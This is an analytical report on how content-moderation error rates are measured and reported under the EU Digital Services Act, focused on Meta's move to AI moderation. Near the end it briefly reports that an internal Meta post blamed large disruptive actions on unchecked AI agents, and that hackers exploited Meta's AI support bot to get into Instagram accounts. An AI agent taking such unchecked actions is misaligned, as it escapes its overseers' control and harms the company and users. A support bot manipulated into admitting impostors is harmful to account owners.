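These figures cannot be used to rank the platforms. Violations are rare in live traffic, so a set in which three quarters of the cases are violations probably consists of posts that had already been flagged. High recall on such a set is weak evidence that a system also catches violations that had not been flagged.

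Meta's figures for Facebook and Instagram imply a realistic share of violations, so its reported recall may be close to the true recall. If so, Facebook's automated systems miss about 48% of violating content and Instagram's miss about 27%. Facebook may look worse than TikTok in the table only because it measured something harder.

A system that removed nothing would match YouTube's accuracy on user content, since about 98.9% of the cases were legitimate. The recall of 0.15% is hard to believe. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions on its own initiative under its terms of service. If software took all of them, a recall of 0.15% would imply about 17 billion violating items in six months. The recall figure probably has an unusual denominator, but Trujillo and colleagues don't explain it.

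A company's figures can also differ between its own reports. Facebook's 96% and Instagram's 97% cover automated moderation in the EU. For all removals worldwide in the third quarter of 2025, Meta reported precision of more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram.

### TikTok and Snapchat in detail

TikTok's recall seems to measure how much of its moderation is automated. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* describes the same report and gives the same two percentages, but explains them differently. According to the article, automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without prior human review, and TikTok later confirmed 97.6% of those decisions as accurate. TikTok can only have counted violations it knew about, so if this explanation is right, people dealt with the other 6.2%, and the figure leaves out violations that nobody found.

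Snapchat's three figures are inconsistent. At 95% recall, the system catches 95 of every 100 violating cases and misses five. At 94% precision, it also makes about six wrong blocks for every 95 correct ones. That makes about 11 errors in at least 106 cases, so accuracy should be about 90% or higher, but Snap, which owns Snapchat, reported 84%. Snap may have calculated the measures on different cases or averaged them across countries.

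The table shows what the two companies' main figures measure.

| Figure | What it measures | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok, 97.6% | precision, as judged by TikTok | automated enforcement decisions in the EU |
| TikTok, 93.8% | share handled by software | apparently, violating content that TikTok found |
| TikTok, 4.8% | removals that TikTok reversed | all videos removed worldwide, fourth quarter of 2025 |
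| Snapchat, 94% | precision | not clear |
| Snapchat, 95% | recall | not clear, and inconsistent with its accuracy |

None of these is a usable false-allow rate. The 4.8% comes from Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*, which reports that TikTok removed 175.3 million videos and reinstated 8.4 million after further review. That rate is twice the 2.4% of automated decisions that TikTok counted as wrong in the EU, but the regions, periods and kinds of content differ. Reversal counts also leave out errors that nobody contested, as the Medicare figures showed.

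The same report gives a "proactive removal rate" of 99.1%. Platforms use this term for the share of removals they made before anyone reported the post, so, like Facebook's 94%, it doesn't measure missed violations.

Changes in definitions also make trends unreliable. TikTok (2025) reported 99.2% accuracy for the first half of 2025 and 91.8% on the new template. Its reported removals also rose from 27.8 million to about 112 million, partly because it included comments for the first time. Nobody outside TikTok can tell from these figures whether its moderation got better or worse.

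### Why outsiders cannot check the figures

Platforms must also send the EU a record of each moderation decision that restricts a user's content, with the reason for it. These records go into a public database, which received 630 million from the eight platforms in the second half of 2025. Trujillo and colleagues compared the database with the platforms' reports and found that all eight had problems with consistency, completeness, timing or format.

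One test compared two sources' counts of the actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their terms of service. The counts should match but often do not.

| Platform | Actions in the public database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| YouTube, user content | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
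| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| X | none | 20.9 million |

The records of automation are also unreliable. X marked almost all its decisions in the database as made without automation, even though it made them almost instantly. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but did not mark a single decision in the database as fully automated. A researcher therefore could not use these records to draw a random sample of Facebook's fully automated decisions.

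Few platforms followed the rule to report error rates by language. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages, while X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Snap said it does not generally track the language of posts. The study is inconsistent about whether LinkedIn reported by language or by country. Figures by country are a poor substitute because the figure for Belgium, for example, would combine Dutch, French and German.

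Even with better records, researchers could not calculate error rates. The database contains facts about each decision but not the post itself, so researchers cannot judge whether the decision was right. It also has no records of posts that the platform wrongly left up.

### What prevalence adds

Prevalence estimates from sampled views give some information about missed violations. The platform draws views at random and has the content labelled, so the sample includes posts that its systems allowed. In the earlier example, prevalence shows the difference between the two systems that precision hid. If all posts get the same number of views, violating posts account for 0.08% of views on the cautious system and 0.01% on the broad one.

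Prevalence alone does not give the false-allow rate, because prevalence also depends on how many violating posts users upload. If users of the broad system uploaded about 8,000 violating posts instead of 1,000, its prevalence would also be about 0.08%, even though the system still caught 90% of them. To calculate the false-allow rate, readers also need the number of violating posts removed, in the same unit. Meta measures prevalence in views but counts removals in pieces of content, so readers cannot combine the two.

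The sample also has to be large. At a prevalence of 0.08%, a sample of 100,000 views contains about 80 violating views, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.06% to 0.10%. That interval is too wide to reliably detect a rise from 0.07% to 0.08%. For a much rarer category, a sample of the same size might contain no violations.

The result also depends on the reviewers who label the samples. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram at 0.09–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025, up from 0.06–0.07%. Meta attributed the apparent rise to better training and procedures for these reviewers, which would mean the earlier figures were too low.

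The prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook fell from 0.19–0.20% to 0.15–0.16% in the same quarter, and Meta attributed the drop to adjustments in its detection technology. Meta also announced that AI would help to measure prevalence from its next reports onward. Because the company is changing its enforcement at the same time, it will be harder to tell whether later changes in prevalence come from enforcement or from the new measurement method. Meta could separate the two effects by continuing to label part of the sample with the old method.

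Averages over time can also hide failures. Meta reported that its rate of mistakes stayed consistent in the last quarter of 2025, except for "a very brief period" when a bug more than doubled the number of false positives. If false positives doubled for three days in a 92-day quarter, the quarterly total would rise by only about 3%.

### From fewer removals to AI enforcement

In 2025, Meta reduced automated removals to make fewer mistakes and began relying more on user reports for milder violations. TechRound reported that the prevalence of bullying on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% in the first quarter, a relative increase of about 15%. Meta judged that the reduction in wrongful removals was worth this increase, but outsiders cannot assess that judgment without both the false-allow and false-block rates.

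The company was already using language models to take posts out of the review queue when the models were highly confident that the posts broke no rules. Taking a post out of the queue was an automatic decision to allow it, so checking these decisions requires a false-allow rate.

Meta (2026) announced a larger change in March 2026. It would introduce more advanced AI enforcement over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture among the companies that had supplied reviewers. Meta's main condition for handing over work is that the AI must consistently outperform existing methods. To test this, Meta compares the AI's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. People still write the policies, evaluate the systems and make the most consequential decisions.

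Meta considers AI well suited to repetitive reviews of graphic content, which spares people from looking at it. It says the same of drug sales and scams, where offenders constantly change their tactics, so test results go out of date fastest in those two categories.

In early results from the announcement, the AI found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. This result is the most useful because it covers both errors in one category, although it doesn't include rates. In another test, the AI found 5,000 login-theft attempts a day that no team had caught before, but Meta did not say how many it missed. User reports of people impersonating the most targeted celebrities fell by over 80%, which could reflect fewer impersonators, better detection or less reporting.

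### The claim of 13% fewer mistakes

By June 2026, language models had replaced about half of Meta's requests for human review, according to a Financial Times report summarised in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. Meta planned to raise the share to 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. It told the newspaper that its models made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations.

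Both percentages are relative, and Meta gave no baseline for either. If reviewers find 500 of 1,000 violations, finding 10% more reduces the false-allow rate from 50% to 45%. If they find only 50, the rate falls from 95% to 94.5%. The 13% figure is also ambiguous. If it means that a smaller share of removals is wrong, the number of wrong removals could still rise. For example, if removals doubled and the share that was wrong fell by 13%, there would be 74% more wrong removals.

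Some employees disagreed with Meta's account. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* cites an insider who told the Financial Times that the models still removed or hid harmless posts and that oversight was inadequate for such a fast rollout. Others complained that Meta had too few performance measures, which Meta denied.

*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises further complaints, published in the Guardian in November. Employees described the transition as a mess, with some teams cut to half or two thirds of their former size and others gone. They said that the AI often misunderstood nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and that users found it harder to get mistakes corrected. Meta replied that its "latest tests" showed 13% fewer mistakes and 10% more violations found, on average. These figures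 were the same as in June. The Financial Times also reported in June that Meta had recently told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark. A new model must be tested separately, so Meta should say which model it tested and when.

Meta's average and the employees' complaints could both be accurate. Suppose human reviewers make 1,000 mistakes, 800 on English posts and 200 on posts in other languages. If the AI makes 600 in English and 270 in other languages, the total falls by 13% to 870, but mistakes in other languages rise by 35%.

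The employees' accounts cannot provide an error rate, because staff who handle difficult complaints see many errors and few correct decisions. But these staff are well placed to notice that a team has disappeared or that a user cannot reach anyone, problems that a test of the model's accuracy would not reveal.

A Reuters investigation, *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), has less bearing on accuracy than later articles suggest. It describes a plan to give AI much of the company's daily work and cut many teams by up to 60%. Meta cut about 10% of its staff in May but cancelled planning for a second round. The Next Web's *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (2026) adds that major technical and security incidents rose 40% in a year, and that an internal post attributed large disruptive actions to unchecked AI agents. These incidents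 concern Meta's internal systems, and neither article gives an error rate for moderation. The articles are evidence that Meta was under pressure to automate quickly and sometimes did so badly.

The March announcement also introduced an AI support assistant that can reset passwords. In June, hackers exploited Meta's AI support bot to get into high-profile Instagram accounts. Letting an impostor into an account is a false allow with severe consequences, but it would barely change an average error rate over routine support requests.

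### A leaked figure on Arabic posts

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, accepts that automated moderation will continue but wants stronger accountability. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, York and McSherry (2026) begin the group's argument with a statistic about errors involving terrorist content, from documents that former Facebook employee Frances Haugen leaked. They attribute the errors to Facebook's algorithms.

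An earlier account of the documents, MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021), reported that human moderators flagged inoffensive Arabic posts as terrorist content 77% of the time. Many of the moderators were Moroccan and struggled with the language's 30 or so dialects, sometimes using Google Translate. The article also describes error-prone AI filters, so both people and software contributed to wrongful removals in the region. The Independent quotes an internal document: "We were incorrectly enforcing counterterrorism content in Arabic".

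The 77% figure has no stated denominator. Taken literally, it would be a false-block rate, meaning that moderators flagged 77 of every 100 harmless Arabic posts they saw. It could also mean that 77 of every 100 posts they flagged were harmless, which would be a precision of 23%. The second reading seems more plausible, but the news reports do not show which is correct. Either way, the figure covers one category in one language several years ago, so it is not an estimate of how well Meta's current AI works.

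"Better than human reviewers" is a weak standard if the reviewers are often wrong. If reviewers were wrong 77% of the time and an AI system made 13% fewer mistakes, it would still be wrong 67% of the time. The Financial Times reported that Meta trained its models on reviewers' past decisions, including decisions on appeals. A model trained this way can learn the reviewers' mistakes, and a test that relies on similar reviewers for the right answers would count those mistakes as correct.

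### Data that would settle the dispute

Meta could settle most of the dispute with one experiment. It would draw posts at random from each category and language, including posts that its systems had left up, and add confirmed violations where the random samples contain too few. The AI and the ordinary reviewers would separately decide the same posts. Independent experts fluent in the language would then label the posts without seeing either decision, and Meta would publish the number of false allows and false blocks for the AI and for the reviewers.

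The number of posts needed is manageable for a company of this size. If 10% of reviewers' removals are wrong, a 13% relative improvement would reduce that share to 8.7%. Detecting that difference with 80% probability takes about 7,900 removals from each side if the samples are separate. Confirming the improvement separately in each language would take several times as many, but much smaller samples would show whether the error rate had become drastically worse in any language.

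The disagreement is about more than accuracy, so Meta should also publish how long wrongly removed posts stay down, how often a person reviews the appeal, and how both figures have changed since March. An overall improvement would do little to help users who wait months to recover an account.

Some outsiders may be able to obtain such data without waiting for Meta to publish it. The DSA requires yearly independent audits of very large platforms and gives approved researchers access to internal data for studying certain risks. Meta also reported in March that the Oversight Board, which reviews its moderation decisions, would examine its approach to disabling accounts for the first time. People make the final decision on appeals in these cases, but that does not help users who never appeal. The Board could therefore ask for an audit of a random sample of disabled accounts, whether or not their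 owners appealed.

Meta does not have to accept every Board recommendation. It says it has committed to 80% of the 326 it has answered, but that figure includes recommendations whose feasibility it will only explore.
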